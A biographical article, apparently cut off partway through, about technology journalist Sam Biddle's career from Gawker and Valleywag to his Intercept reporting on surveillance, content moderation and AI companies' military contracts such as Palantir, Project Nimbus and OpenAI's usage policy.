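# Sam Biddle: From Gawker and Valleywag to Reporting on AI and the Military at The Intercept

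## Gizmodo, Valleywag and Gawker, to 2016

Sam Biddle is an American technology journalist and the senior technology reporter at The Intercept, a US nonprofit news site that has covered national security since 2014. On his personal website, he describes his beat as privacy threats, surveillance, defense "and other unpleasant topics". In recent years he has also covered AI companies' contracts with the military. Before The Intercept, he worked for Gawker Media, a New York blog company, where he wrote for the technology site Gizmodo, edited the Silicon Valley gossip blog Valleywag and then became a senior writer at Gawker, the company's main site. His work there made him well known and widely disliked in the industry he covered. His time there ended as the company went bankrupt after losing a lawsuit that a Silicon Valley billionaire had paid for.

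### Gawker Media and Gizmodo

Nick Denton, a former Financial Times journalist, started Gawker with Elizabeth Spiers in 2002 as a gossip blog about the New York media. Its premise, as Denton liked to put it, was that what journalists tell each other over drinks is more interesting than what they print, according to e-flux's *Who killed Gawker?*, an excerpt from an essay by the former editor-in-chief Max Read. Gawker's writers usually published more than 20 posts on a weekday, drawing on anonymous tips, other outlets' mistakes and some reporting of their own. Read recalls that politeness there was "actively objectionable" and that the site's readers, many of them young and badly paid, shared its scorn for the people at the top. Reason's *Bullies and Hypocrites*, a hostile article about the site, reports that Gawker judged a story by whether it was true and whether it was interesting.

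By 2014 the company had eight sites and about 300 employees. In a memo reproduced in Digiday's *Nick Denton to Gawker staff*, Denton boasted that it had become profitable without venture or corporate money. It therefore had no outside investors who could tell the writers to calm down, but advertisers could, and some tried to that year because of Biddle.

Biddle studied philosophy at Johns Hopkins University. Inside The Newsroom's podcast interview *#36 — Sam Biddle (The Intercept)* lists the Washington local news site DCist and the news digest Newser among his past employers. Privacy was part of his work before he ran the gossip blog Valleywag. He was at Gizmodo by February 2012, when the New York radio station WNYC had him on to discuss how Path, Twitter and other companies accessed their users' data. He returned to the station that December, still at Gizmodo, to explain the anger over Instagram's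 new terms of service.

### Valleywag and its critics

Gawker Media launched the first Valleywag in February 2006 under Nick Douglas, whose opening post reported that Google co-founder Larry Page had dated Marissa Mayer, a senior Google employee. The justification was that reporters on the beat already knew about such things and kept quiet to stay on good terms with Google. Owen Thomas took over in 2007. Talking Biz News' *Silicon Valley's Valleywag tweaks tech industry* (2008) reports that, by his count, the blog passed 5 million page views in March 2008. The following month Hacker News, a link-sharing site popular with programmers, banned Valleywag stories. Its founder, Paul Graham, complained that their titles were nearly always the most interesting part.

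Thomas also wrote a 2007 post about the sexuality of Peter Thiel, the investor who co-founded PayPal. Thomas has maintained that the post did not out Thiel, because a wide circle of people in the Bay Area already knew he was gay. Thiel disagreed, and Gawker Media learned in 2016 how strongly he objected. The company closed Valleywag in February 2011.

Biddle reopened Valleywag on April 22, 2013, with a post headed "Sorry to Disrupt". He told the New York Times that he wanted to make fun of the technology world's "lack of self-awareness". Adweek's *Do Tech Blogs Give Free PR to Silicon Valley?* contrasted this aim with the flattering coverage the industry was getting elsewhere. Much of the new blog was short, fast and rude. Biddle mocked expensive weddings, a laundry service for the rich and tech workers who took boats to get around a transit strike. One post attacked a venture capital firm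 for sponsoring a professional ultimate frisbee team. Eisenhood shared that post with readers of a frisbee news site, with evident pleasure, in *Valleywag Mocks Ultimate, San Jose Spiders*.

Two posts from the summer of 2013 show Biddle's method and its risks. In August he wrote about a detail in a Vogue profile of Mayer, by then the chief executive of Yahoo. She and her husband had bid $33,000 for a children's playhouse that took a forklift to deliver. Biddle's headline was "Yahoo! CEO's Backyard Playhouse Is Bigger Than Your Apartment". Farhad Manjoo, writing in Slate (2013), provided context that the post had glossed over. Mayer had bought the playhouse at a charity auction that pays for repairs to the homes of older and poorer residents, and which had raised more than $3 million. The largest playhouses there measured 8 feet by 10, and another, a copy of the local baseball park, had sold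 for $101,000. Biddle replied on Twitter that "buying your kid a play mansion is obscene, period".

The other post was about a four-day strike on BART, San Francisco's commuter railway. Sarah Lacy, who founded the technology news site PandoDaily, said on public radio that people in tech believe in meritocracy, in working hard and building something, which she called "sort of directly opposite to unions". Biddle's headline was "Sarah Lacy Is a Free Market Monster". He then made up a speech for her, in which the strikers had inconvenienced the only people who matter, and suggested that she and her friends would happily see private cars replace the trains. Manjoo pointed out that a few days earlier Lacy had called for the city to do more for public transport, in an article that Biddle mentioned but did not link to. PandoDaily had also been attacking the car service Uber for its contempt for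 city regulation.

Manjoo was plainly right about the private cars, since Biddle attributed to Lacy nearly the opposite of what she had written. Manjoo's other argument, that every poll showed the public was against the strikers too, is weaker. It shows that the strike was unpopular but doesn't address Lacy's remark about unions.

Manjoo's column stung partly because he had welcomed the revival and thought Biddle a funny writer and a dogged reporter. He wrote that Valleywag was too often "shooting designer fish in a gold-plated barrel". He also thought it was wrong to portray the industry as libertarian, since most people in Silicon Valley vote for Democrats and for higher taxes. He wanted Biddle to ask whether technology was making inequality worse, and why people who say they care about privacy never act like it.

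Others were less friendly. Lacy objected to Biddle's working habits in a New York Times profile of him, quoted in *A blogger takes aim at Silicon Valley* (Roush, 2013): "Not calling people before you write about them is not noble." She and others also doubted that anyone could report on the Valley from New York. Biddle held that Lacy's site, PandoDaily, did the bidding of the companies it covered. Paul Carr, who wrote for PandoDaily, told the Times that Valleywag's mission was to expose corruption and that Biddle was only pointing at rich people. On December 26, 2013, Carr called Biddle a "grotesque hypocrite" in PandoDaily, under a headline about Denton's "phony, hypocritical class war against tech workers".

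Lacy and Carr worked for a competitor and were both regular targets of the blog, which is a reason to discount their contempt somewhat. The complaint about phone calls can be judged regardless of who made it. In April 2014 Laura Bennett, profiling Biddle for New York magazine, called him "perhaps the most hated journalist in the Bay Area". That opinion was not universal, since Vanity Fair put him on a list of "News Disrupters" that September.

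### The Justine Sacco tweet

On Friday, December 20, 2013, Justine Sacco, who ran communications for the internet company IAC, posted a joke before an 11-hour flight from London to Cape Town: "Going to Africa. Hope I don't get AIDS. Just kidding. I'm white!" She had about 200 followers. BuzzFeed's *This Is How A Woman's Offensive Tweet Became The World's Top Story* reconstructs the rest of the day. Someone emailed the tweet to Biddle, who published a brief item about it on Valleywag about three hours after Sacco posted it, then shared the item on Twitter at 1:30 p.m. New York time. It was a slow afternoon, and other reporters noticed at once. Sacco's plane had no Wi-Fi, so she couldn't delete or explain the tweet while strangers around the world counted down to her arrival, using the hashtag #HasJustineLandedYet almost 100,000 times.

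IAC fired her the next day in a statement that also asked people not to condemn someone it had known as "a decent person at core". Biddle showed no regret. He tweeted that nobody would care that he had been first, and congratulated himself for having "united black and white twitters".

Biddle's item brought the joke from a couple of hundred people to the press, and the tweet probably wouldn't have spread without some such step. BuzzFeed argued that no one person could claim to have turned the item into a storm. That seems fair, though BuzzFeed staff had been among the journalists who joined in early.

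Biddle's later post about Sacco was more clearly his own doing. Sacco spent a month in Ethiopia doing unpaid publicity for a nonprofit, as Digiday's *The Justine Sacco redemption tour* recounts, and then took a job at Hot or Not, an old website for rating strangers' looks that was trying to become a dating app. Biddle wrote on Valleywag, "Two lousy has-beens, gunning for a comeback together."

Biddle and Sacco met over dinner and margaritas about six months after the tweet. Biddle published an account of the meeting on Gawker on December 20, 2014, a year to the day after his original item. In a passage that Jerz (2015) quotes, he wrote that he had told Sacco he was sorry his post had "teleported her into a world of media scrutiny and misery". He also explained that he had posted it because Twitter disasters were the quickest source of outrage, "and outrage is traffic". Adweek's *Gawker's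 Sam Biddle Sits Down With His Twitter Prey* called the piece one of the best things he had written.

Thilk (2014), a blogger, read Biddle's apology over and over, still found it "extremely odd", and kept getting stuck on the passage that began by calling the Sacco item "a natural post". The phrase is awkward in an apology. Biddle conceded the harm and the motive, but he also made the item sound routine, which at Valleywag it more or less was.

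Jon Ronson's account followed in the New York Times in February 2015, after a year of interviews with Sacco. Uproxx's *What Happened To Justine Sacco, The Woman Whose Life Was Ruined* reports that Sacco told Ronson she had meant the tweet as an ironic joke about the bubble Americans live in, and never imagined anyone would take it literally. If so, Valleywag had presented a clumsy joke about privilege as a racist one. The evidence for this is Sacco's own later account, since her December 2013 statement called the tweet "needless and careless" without giving that explanation. But a reporter who had waited for her to land could have asked her. Uproxx adds that Sacco and Biddle had become good friends, and that she had a new job in public relations but would not tell the Times where.

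### "Bring Back Bullying"

Between the dinner and the published apology, Biddle himself became the target of a pile-on over his tweets about Gamergate. Gamergate was a 2014 online campaign that its supporters described as a revolt against corrupt video game journalism. It became notorious for harassment and threats of violence against women in the games industry. Biddle had already written a Valleywag post about the minor right-wing figures who had attached themselves to it. On October 16 he tweeted that Gamergate confirmed an old truth, that "nerds should be constantly shamed and degraded into submission", and followed that with "Bring Back Bullying".

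He was joking, and Business Insider's *Adobe Pulls Gawker Sponsorship After A Writer Tweeted A Joke About Bullying* quotes him as saying that he had not seen anyone outside Gamergate who missed the joke. Gamergate supporters replied that the tweets proved they were the ones being bullied. They circulated a list of Gawker's advertisers and flooded those companies and Biddle's bosses with messages demanding that he be fired.

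The best-known result was Adobe's withdrawal, which most accounts overstate. On October 21, Adobe tweeted that it "stands against bullying" and had asked Gawker to remove its logo. TechYes (2014) reported that Adobe also said it was not a Gawker advertiser. The logo had been on a page of "brand partners" that Gawker had taken down some days before. Mercedes-Benz did suspend its advertising but later resumed it. Digiday (2014) listed Adobe, BMW and Intel as lost advertisers and Discover and Electronic Arts as having paused, although Business Insider connects Intel's withdrawal with a different website, Gamasutra.

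How much Biddle's tweets cost Gawker is still in dispute. Gawker's editor-in-chief at the time, Read, wrote that week that the company had lost thousands of dollars and might lose millions. At a staff meeting in December, the loss was put at "seven figures", according to Talking Points Memo (2014), which drew on a report in Capital New York. Biddle asked at the meeting how much the company was spending on Kinja, its publishing software. Denton told him it was about five times what his tweets had cost, and the staff laughed.

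In February 2017 The Verge put the loss at $7 million, citing one unnamed source. Two former Gawker executives, John Cook and Joel Johnson, said publicly that it was about $1 million. Paste's *Gawker, Gamergate, and a Lesson in How Not to Do Journalism* (2017) reports that Biddle objected to one anonymous source outweighing two named ones, and that The Verge eventually added the lower figure beside its own. Cook and Johnson had some reason to play down the damage, but Cook's arithmetic is persuasive. The company took in $45 million in 2014, so $7 million would have been more than half of its revenue in a typical quarter.

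Biddle apologized for the tweets, and Johnson, then the editorial director, called them a bad joke. Denton had insisted on the apology over the objections of Johnson and Read, so it is hard to know how much Biddle meant it. Other staff were furious. Tommy Craggs, who edited the sports site Deadspin, called the apology "a really bad move" for a company that claimed to put true things on the internet. When Denton then rearranged the management, Johnson lost his post and Craggs became executive editor, which suggests that Denton didn't hold the objection against Craggs.

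Criticism came from outside Gamergate too. Brianna Wu, a game developer who had left her home after death threats from its supporters, found the tweets "tone deaf", though she disagreed with Adobe's response. The Columbia Journalism Review (2014) accepted that Biddle was probably joking but argued that Gawker was the internet's bully because it picked on weaker competitors. Its examples included the New York Times and BuzzFeed, though neither was an obviously weak competitor. A stronger example of bullying was Gawker's repeated claims, without hard evidence, that a Fox News anchor was gay.

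### Back at Gawker, and the bankruptcy

Within days of the Adobe tweet, Gawker announced that Biddle would take a month's "sabbatical" and return as a senior writer at Gawker. His co-editor Nitasha Tiku took over Valleywag (Poynter, 2014) but left for The Verge about a month later. Johnson told Business Insider that the blog would "putter along" until a replacement started (*Valleywag Lead Editor Nitasha Tiku Joins The Verge*). The next editor, Dan Lyons, stepped down within the year, and Gawker Media shut Valleywag for the second time at the end of 2015, as it turned Gawker into a politics site.

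As a senior writer, Biddle covered more serious subjects. When The Intercept (2016) announced his hiring, it credited him with exposing Uber's treatment of labor, Facebook's data mining, teenage hackers and misconduct at startups. The Intercept was praising its own new hire, but these subjects are closer than playhouses to what Manjoo had asked for. Near the end of his time at Gawker, Biddle also worked on its 2016 election coverage, according to Mullin (2016).

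In July 2015 Gawker published, and then removed, a story that outed a married media executive. Fortune (2015), reporting on the row that followed, noted that the company's head of advertising partnerships had recently brought up Biddle by name in a meeting. Denton was by then talking about a "Gawker tax", the money the company lost because any of its brands might cause a controversy at any moment. He put it at around $20 million a year, the gap between his company's revenue and that of its rival Vox Media.

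The lawsuit that ended the company concerned a story Biddle had nothing to do with. Gawker had published part of a sex tape of the former wrestler Hulk Hogan, who sued for invasion of privacy, and in March 2016 a Florida jury awarded him $140 million. It then emerged that Thiel had been paying for the case, which he later said he did partly because Gawker had outed him. Gawker Media filed for bankruptcy on June 10. Ingram (2016), in *Gawker Bankruptcy Filing Means Peter Thiel Has Already Won*, treated the filing as the end of the contest, but Denton told Fortune (2016) two weeks later that he felt relieved, had a deal with the publisher Ziff Davis, and expected to win all the cases that Thiel was backing.

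Ingram was closer to right. The broadcaster Univision bought the company's sites for $135 million that August but did not want Gawker itself. In a memo that Fortune (2016) quoted, Denton told his staff that he had found no buyer for it, and blamed the campaign against the site's ethos and its former writers.

Thiel argued in the New York Times that "cruelty and recklessness were intrinsic parts of Gawker's business model". Scocca (2016), in *Gawker Was Murdered by Gaslight*, replied on Gawker that this was a lie with a billion dollars behind it. Biddle's record offers some support for both views. He had written that outrage is traffic, which is close to Thiel's charge. But the same newsroom produced the reporting on Uber and Facebook, which needed the same freedom to offend. In Gawker's last post, published on August 22, 2016, Denton described the site as an experiment "constrained only by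 law", according to Newser. Biddle had announced his move to The Intercept on June 13, three days after the bankruptcy filing.

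## Surveillance and platform rules at The Intercept, from 2016

The Intercept announced Biddle's hiring on June 13, 2016, in a post that was partly about Peter Thiel. It thought the technology industry had received too little "adversarial coverage" and wanted a reporter who would hold powerful institutions to account and show how technology can undermine privacy. It argued that technology companies had come to feel entitled to a certain kind of treatment from the press, and that Thiel's campaign against Gawker was an extreme case. The Intercept promised that it had the money to defend its reporting in court.

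That money came from another technology billionaire, eBay founder Pierre Omidyar, who had pledged $250 million in 2013 for a news organization led by the journalists Glenn Greenwald and Laura Poitras. They had broken the story of Edward Snowden, a contractor who leaked a huge store of files from the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic spying agency. The Intercept now relies on readers' donations as a key source of funds. Its mission statement includes the line "We're here to change the world, not just describe it."

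Biddle had to work differently at The Intercept. A Valleywag post could start from a magazine profile or a tweet and add attitude, but his main Intercept stories start from leaked files, government contracts or public records. He asks outside experts what the material means, puts questions to the company or agency, and prints the answer or notes that none came. This largely answers Sarah Lacy's old complaint that he didn't call people before writing about them. But a contract only shows what an agency bought, which may differ from what its staff did with it, and an enthusiastic slide may be little more than a sales pitch.

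### Palantir and the NSA

In February 2017 Biddle wrote about Palantir, the data-analysis company that Thiel founded with Alex Karp and Joe Lonsdale in 2004. *How Peter Thiel’s Palantir Helped the NSA Spy on the Whole World* (2017) drew on files from Snowden, most of which came from GCHQ, the NSA's British counterpart. These files concerned the use of Palantir's software with XKEYSCORE, the NSA's system for searching the emails, chats, browsing records and other internet traffic that it and its allies collected in bulk.

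XKEYSCORE returned more data than analysts could read. Palantir's software gathers different kinds of material, such as call records, spreadsheets and images, into one database and displays the connections as graphs, timelines and maps. GCHQ staff first saw it at a conference in 2008, where Palantir's engineers picked out the members of a fictional sect from among Wikipedia users. The GCHQ staff wrote that "you need to see it to believe it", but they worried about the price and about depending on a commercial product. Within two years at least three members of the Five Eyes, the spying alliance of the US, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, were using Palantir. In a 2011 presentation to the NSA, a GCHQ team said it had reviewed 14 systems before choosing Palantir's. An analyst quoted in the slides said the software had cut the initial analysis of three days' activity by at least half.

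Two pieces of software connected Palantir to the spies' data. "XKEYSCORE Helper" imported XKEYSCORE search results into Palantir. In Biddle's example, an analyst could pull every internet address in Moscow and Tehran that had visited a certain website at a certain minute, then load the list into Palantir to look for other links between the addresses or plot them on a map. The other, a plug-in named Kite, converted intelligence data into a standard file format and loaded it into a shared Palantir store. It could repeat an import automatically, and GCHQ could define its own fields for unusual kinds of data. Snowden's files included almost all of Kite's source code.

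The biggest news was the 2011 presentation's statement that analysts from several intelligence agencies had worked with Palantir's computer scientists for nearly three years to create the software. It was already public that the CIA's venture capital arm had invested in the company.

The evidence that GCHQ used Palantir to analyze XKEYSCORE data is very strong. The evidence for the NSA's use is weaker because it consists largely of the names of Palantir tools in pages from the agency's internal encyclopedia, and The Intercept did not have the encyclopedia's entry on Palantir. Biddle gave no example of a person whom an agency had wrongly targeted using Palantir. The "whole world" in the headline describes what XKEYSCORE collected.

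Palantir's spokesman, Matt Long, told Biddle to contact the media team at the same email address Biddle had just used to reach Long. The company did not answer further requests. GCHQ said it worked within a strict legal framework, and the NSA did not respond. Biddle also approached the members of Palantir's privacy advisory council. Only one, the Stanford scholar Omer Tene, gave a substantive reply, saying he was unaware of any specific relationship of the kind Biddle described.

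Biddle disclosed near the top of the story that Thiel had funded a lawsuit against "my former employer". Readers could reasonably suspect a grudge, especially since he called Thiel a "kingly investor" in the next sentence. I don't think a grudge would matter much, because the documents would mean the same thing whoever reported on them.

Palantir's relationship with the NSA had probably ended before Biddle described it. Small Wars Journal's *Palantir's Relationship With America's Spies Has Been Worse Than You'd Think* relays a BuzzFeed News report that Karp told staff in August 2015, referring to the NSA, "we've walked away, or they walked away from us". Ten years later, Karp told the All-In podcast that Palantir "could never get the NSA or the FBI to actually buy our product". The Intercept (2025) contrasted this claim with the files it had published in 2017, and Palantir again did not respond.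 Karp's 2015 remark undercuts the claim at least as much, since it implies that the NSA had been a customer.

### The leaked report on Russian hacking

On June 5, 2017, The Intercept published a top-secret NSA report on Russian military intelligence. The report described an attack on a US supplier of voting software, followed by fraudulent emails to 122 local election officials shortly before the 2016 election. Boing Boing's *Leaked NSA docs* (2017) credits the story to Matthew Cole, Richard Esposito, Sam Biddle and Ryan Grim.

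An anonymous source had mailed the report to The Intercept. Two days before publication, the FBI arrested Reality Winner, a 25-year-old NSA contractor and Air Force veteran. She accepted a plea agreement, and in August 2018 a court sentenced her to 63 months in prison, The Intercept (2018) reported.

The Intercept admitted fault five weeks after the story ran. In The Intercept's *First Look to Support Defense of Reality Winner in Espionage Act Prosecution* (2017), its editor-in-chief, Betsy Reed, wrote that "our practices fell short" of the outlet's standards for protecting sources, and took responsibility. She gave no details, citing the criminal case. Ben Smith, then the media columnist of the New York Times, reported the details in 2020, using more than 100 pages of internal records. According to Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *The Intercept promised to reveal everything. Then its own scandal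 hit*, a reprint of that column, Cole told an intelligence source that the document had arrived by mail from Georgia, where Winner worked. The lead reporter sent the NSA a copy with markings that showed when and where someone had printed it, and The Intercept then published those markings. Cole never consulted The Intercept's digital security specialists, who sat a few steps from his desk.

Biddle's part in this is unclear. Smith reported that Reed and her deputy had given the story to Cole and Esposito, and his column does not mention Biddle. The Intercept's statements about its mistakes do not connect him with the handling of the document either.

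The Intercept (2020) replied to Smith that it was "untrue" that its errors had led to Winner's capture. She had printed the report at work, and the government had other ways to find her. Smith agreed that Winner's carelessness could easily have exposed her. That is a reason to doubt that The Intercept was solely responsible for her imprisonment, but it hardly excuses giving the NSA a marked copy. The Intercept said it had since begun assigning an editor, a lawyer and a security specialist to work with reporters on sensitive stories. Its parent company helped pay for Winner's defense, and nobody at The Intercept lost their job.

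Biddle kept reporting on the attack. In June 2018 he published one of the fraudulent emails, which he found in a warning that the software supplier, VR Systems, had sent to its customers. It looked like ordinary spam. He was also working through state officials' internal emails, which The Intercept had obtained with public records requests. In *The Persecution of Reality Winner* (2018), an Intercept podcast episode, he said that election officials had learned of the attack from the news, and he called the government's failure to tell them "grossly irresponsible". A Senate Intelligence Committee report supported his factual claim, finding that many state officials had first heard of the Russian attempts from the press or from a public hearing in June 2017. This is good evidence that the leak served the public. It is less certain whether the emails did any damage. VR Systems told Biddle it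 knew of no customer who had opened the attachments, but it wasn't sure exactly who had received them.

### From Snowden's files to public records

Biddle returned to Snowden's archive in March 2018 with a story about bitcoin, the digital currency. In internal reports from March 2013, the NSA called bitcoin its "#1 priority" among such currencies. Anyone can read bitcoin's ledger of transactions, but it identifies users only by codes. To find out who they were, the NSA used a program called MONKEYROCKET, which tapped network equipment for data from the Middle East, Europe, South America and Asia.

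The files also described MONKEYROCKET as a "non-Western Internet anonymization service" with many users in Iran and China. The long-term plan was to attract terrorists to this supposedly private browsing product and exploit what they did on it. Bitcoin users who relied on it for secrecy would have been sending their data to the NSA. The Intercept (2018) could not establish what the product was. Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins, thought it sounded like a virtual private network, a service that reroutes traffic to hide what a person does online. He also worried that such an operation would make people distrust privacy software in countries where dissidents need it.

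The NSA declined to comment. Biddle raised the possibility that the agency's data had secretly helped the FBI catch Ross Ulbricht, who ran the online drug market Silk Road. The timing fits, but there is little other evidence, and Biddle acknowledged that the files contained nothing about this.

The Intercept closed its Snowden archive in 2019, after budget cuts and a dispute with Poitras over how to protect it. By then it had published more than 100 articles from the files. Biddle's later surveillance stories rely more on procurement records, often supplied by activists or other journalists, and concern agencies that operate inside the United States.

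The longest-running of these is about LexisNexis, best known for its legal research database. The Intercept (2021) revealed that a sister business, LexisNexis Risk Solutions, had signed a $16.8 million contract with Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the agency that carries out deportations. Mijente, a Latino advocacy group, shared the contract with Biddle. Less than two years earlier, LexisNexis had told law professors that it was not helping ICE build "data infrastructure". Jennifer Richman, a company spokesperson, now said that the contract complied with President Biden's new immigration policies and that the data came mainly from public government records. A follow-up, *ICE Searched LexisNexis Database Over 1 Million Times in Just Seven Months*, reported 1,211,643 searches in usage logs from 2021.

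In June 2023 Biddle obtained an unredacted description of the work, which the journalist Asher Stockler had received through a records request. The Intercept's *LexisNexis Is Selling Your Personal Data to ICE* (2023) reports that more than 11,000 ICE officials were using the service as of 2021. The system gave them 30 million new license plate records a month. An investigator could place up to 2,500 plates on a watchlist and receive an alert when a camera detected one. Investigators could also add a car by photographing it with a phone. For immigration cases, searches could go back five years.

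Biddle's headline said that ICE was trying to "predict crimes". The claim rests on a phrase in the document about identifying potentially criminal and fraudulent behavior before it can "materialize". The phrase could refer to something sinister or to ordinary fraud screening, and the document doesn't make clear which. The license plate tracking is better documented, although The Intercept clarified a day later that the scans came from a competitor, Thomson Reuters. Richman did not answer specific questions but said the company's work broke no law or federal policy. ICE did not respond.

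Biddle wrote about Palantir again in April 2026, using Internal Revenue Service (IRS) contract documents that the watchdog group American Oversight had obtained and given to him. The Intercept's *Palantir Is Helping Trump’s IRS Conduct “Massive-Scale” Data Mining* (2026) reports that the agency had paid Palantir more than $130 million for a system that IRS criminal investigators had used since 2018. The system lets them search tax returns, bank statements, health insurance data and cryptocurrency wallets together, and map who has called, texted or emailed whom. Neither Palantir nor the IRS replied to Biddle.

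The system's stated purpose is to catch tax fraud and money laundering. Biddle worried about who now controls it, citing a Wall Street Journal report that the IRS's criminal division was turning, at Trump's direction, toward investigating left-leaning groups. The contract documents show that Palantir's tools would suit such investigations, but not that anyone has used them that way.

Four days earlier Biddle had published a story based on public data rather than a leak. The Los Angeles police and Skydio, which makes their drones, publish flight data for a program meant to get cameras to emergencies before officers arrive. John Wiseman, a software engineer, found that the drones had also gone to protests. The Intercept's *LAPD Deployed Drones to Spy on No Kings Protest* (2026) counts at least 31 launches over a January 31 march against immigration raids and 32 over a March 28 rally against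 the Trump administration. At the rally, the drones arrived at 2 p.m., three and a half hours before police ordered the crowd to disperse.

Lieutenant Matthew Jacobs told Biddle that the police recorded only when a crime was occurring, and that "99 percent of the time" drones went to protests because a commander had reported one. He added that the department sometimes just wanted to know how big a crowd was. Flight data can't show whether a camera was recording, so "spy" in the headline slightly overstates the evidence.

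MyNewsLA credits the story with bringing closer scrutiny of the drones, and the city's police commissioners questioned the program's manager, Detective Michael Hackman, the following week. According to LAist's *LAPD is using drones more than ever to watch crowds during protests* (2026), Hackman said that flights over peaceful protests were used to assess the size and behavior of crowds. He linked one of the March 28 flights to a report of someone possibly throwing objects. His account is hard to reconcile with Jacobs's 99 percent figure.

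### Platform rules

Biddle has also used leaked documents to report on content moderation, which is how platforms set and enforce rules on what users may post. Platforms publish general rules, but their moderators work from longer internal instructions that users never see.

In March 2020 Biddle and two colleagues from The Intercept's Brazilian edition, Paulo Victor Ribeiro and Tatiana Dias, published instructions from the video app TikTok. One set told moderators to keep videos of people who looked ugly, poor or disabled out of the app's main recommendation feed, reasoning that such videos would put off new users. Another restricted political speech in live broadcasts, including anything that harmed "national honor". TikTok answered that most of the live broadcast rules were no longer in use or had never been in force, and that the rules about appearance had been an early, blunt attempt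 to prevent bullying. That explanation doesn't fit well with the document's own stated reason, which was to attract users.

Facebook's policy on "dangerous individuals and organizations" bars certain people and groups from the platform and limits what other users may say about them. The company had kept the list secret, although its Oversight Board, which reviews its moderation decisions, had recommended publishing it. In October 2021 Biddle published a leaked copy with more than 4,000 entries, along with the instructions for applying it. Facebook sorted the names into three tiers. Users could not praise or support anyone in the strictest tier, which covered terrorists, hate groups and criminal organizations. They had more freedom to discuss armed rebel groups, and more still to discuss the militias in the lowest tier.

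The terrorism entries drew heavily on US government sanctions lists, and most of the names were Middle Eastern, South Asian or Muslim. The militias in the lowest tier were mostly right-wing American groups. Biddle and the experts he consulted saw a double standard, in which Facebook applied American foreign policy to users worldwide. Brian Fishman, who ran the policy at Facebook, replied that the company banned thousands of organizations, including more than 250 white supremacist groups in its top tiers, and that secrecy made its rules harder to evade. The bans on white supremacist groups are a fair answer to the charge that Facebook was lenient toward the far right in general, but they don't explain why users should have to obey a list they could not read.

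In January 2025 Facebook's parent company, Meta, loosened its rules on hateful speech. Two days later Biddle published leaked training material with examples of posts moderators should now leave up, such as one calling Mexican immigrants trash. Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, had defended the change by arguing that people should be able to say on its platforms what they can say on television or in Congress. Biddle's earlier stories had mostly criticized Facebook for removing too much, but this one criticized it for removing too little. The two criticisms are compatible if he objects to whom the rules protect, but they don't make a consistent case for more moderation or for less.

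Biddle has also covered governments' own use of the platforms. In April 2026 he reported that Al-Fassel and Pishtaz News, which look like independent Middle Eastern news outlets and have active social media accounts, are US government operations (Biddle, 2026). The disclosure appeared only behind an "About" link at the bottom of their sites. His colleague Lee Fang wrote a better-known Intercept story in 2022 about Twitter's help for Pentagon propaganda accounts.

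## The turn to AI companies: Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, 2018 to 2024

The agencies in Biddle's surveillance stories tended to collect more data than their staff could look at. GCHQ had turned to Palantir for this reason. In 2020 US Customs and Border Protection turned to Google for AI tools to process images from its surveillance towers. Following the data would lead a reporter to the companies selling AI to sort through it. Unlike most military contractors, several of these companies had published rules about what they would not do.

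Google had such rules because its employees revolted in 2018 over Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to analyze drone footage with AI. Other reporters broke that story, and Biddle retold it in May 2026 with assistance from William Fitzgerald, who had helped organize the employees' campaign. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, responded to the revolt by promising that the company would not pursue AI whose main purpose was to injure people. Google's "AI principles" also ruled out uses that violate widely accepted principles of international law and human rights. But when Defense One asked how the principles fitted with Google's Pentagon work, a spokesperson said the military could use the company's technology "fairly broadly".

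### Project Nimbus

In April 2021, Israel's finance ministry announced Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion cloud computing system that Google and Amazon would build for the government, "the defense establishment and others". Little else was public, and most people at Google did not know what the system would be able to do.

Biddle's *Documents Reveal Advanced AI Tools Google Is Selling to Israel* (The Intercept, 2022) drew on Google's own training slides and videos, which were on a public online portal for Nimbus users. Jack Poulson, who had resigned from Google in protest in 2018 and by then ran the watchdog group Tech Inquiry, had found the portal's address in Israeli contracting documents.

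The materials showed that Israel was getting the full set of AI tools on Google's cloud, which could detect faces, sort images by content, track objects and try to identify emotions in pictures, speech and writing. Google had put some limits on its ready-made image tool, which could detect a face in a photograph but not identify the person. Another tool, AutoML, let customers use Google's computers to train their own models on their own data for nearly any purpose. According to one presentation, a customer could then download the finished model and run it offline. A government that already had a large collection of labeled photographs could therefore presumably build the face recognition that Google did not sell ready-made, and use it without Google being able to monitor it.

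Some of the technology looked feeble. In one demonstration, Google's software examined the grinning face at the entrance to Sydney's Luna Park. It rated the face "very unlikely" to be showing any of the emotions on its list, and scored the site higher as a place of worship (83 percent) than as an amusement park (64 percent). In a webinar, someone asked whether Nimbus could detect lying. "I'm a bit scared to answer that question," a Google engineer replied, apparently joking, before saying that in principle it could. A colleague added that this would take a lot of data. Researchers widely regard this kind of lie detection as junk science, and a Google worker told Biddle that the answer should have been no.

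The documents are strong evidence of what Google was offering but, as Biddle acknowledged, no evidence of what Israel did with it. Most of them were standard materials Google gave to cloud customers elsewhere. Google did not respond to him. One employee told him the company had "no technical capacity" to monitor what customers did with its services.

Biddle (2024) later reported, in *Israel's leading arms makers required to use Google & Amazon cloud services*, that both the defense ministry and the army were Nimbus customers. Google had been telling the public and its own staff that it worked only with civilian ministries, according to Slashdot's *Google Reportedly Worked Directly With Israel's Military On AI Tools*, which relays a report in The Verge. The Verge's report concerned other documents, which described Google's cloud staff working directly with the Israeli military in the weeks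 after Hamas's attack of October 7, 2023.

The Intercept's *Google Worried It Couldn't Control How Israel Uses Project Nimbus, Files Reveal* (2025) describes the most damaging document, a confidential internal report from before Google signed the deal. The report shows that Google already knew it would be unable to control what Israel and its military did with the technology, which was the employee's complaint in 2022. The Asser Institute's *Google skips due diligence for cloud services to Israel* adds that the contract obliged Google to obstruct other countries' criminal investigations into Israel's use of its services. León Castellanos-Jankiewicz, an institute researcher who reviewed the files, told The Intercept that Google's foreknowledge might expose it to legal liability. By the end of 2024, however, nobody had tied a particular injury to a Google tool. The OECD's *Project Nimbus* (2024),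 an entry in a database of AI incidents, classed the project as a "hazard" because no harm had been confirmed.

### OpenAI and "military and warfare"

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, started with a much stricter rule. Its usage policy, which sets out what customers may not do with its models, banned "military and warfare" altogether. In The Intercept's *Can the Pentagon Use ChatGPT?* (2023), Biddle called the policy remarkably strong and clear by the industry's standards, then tried to find out whether it had any practical effect.

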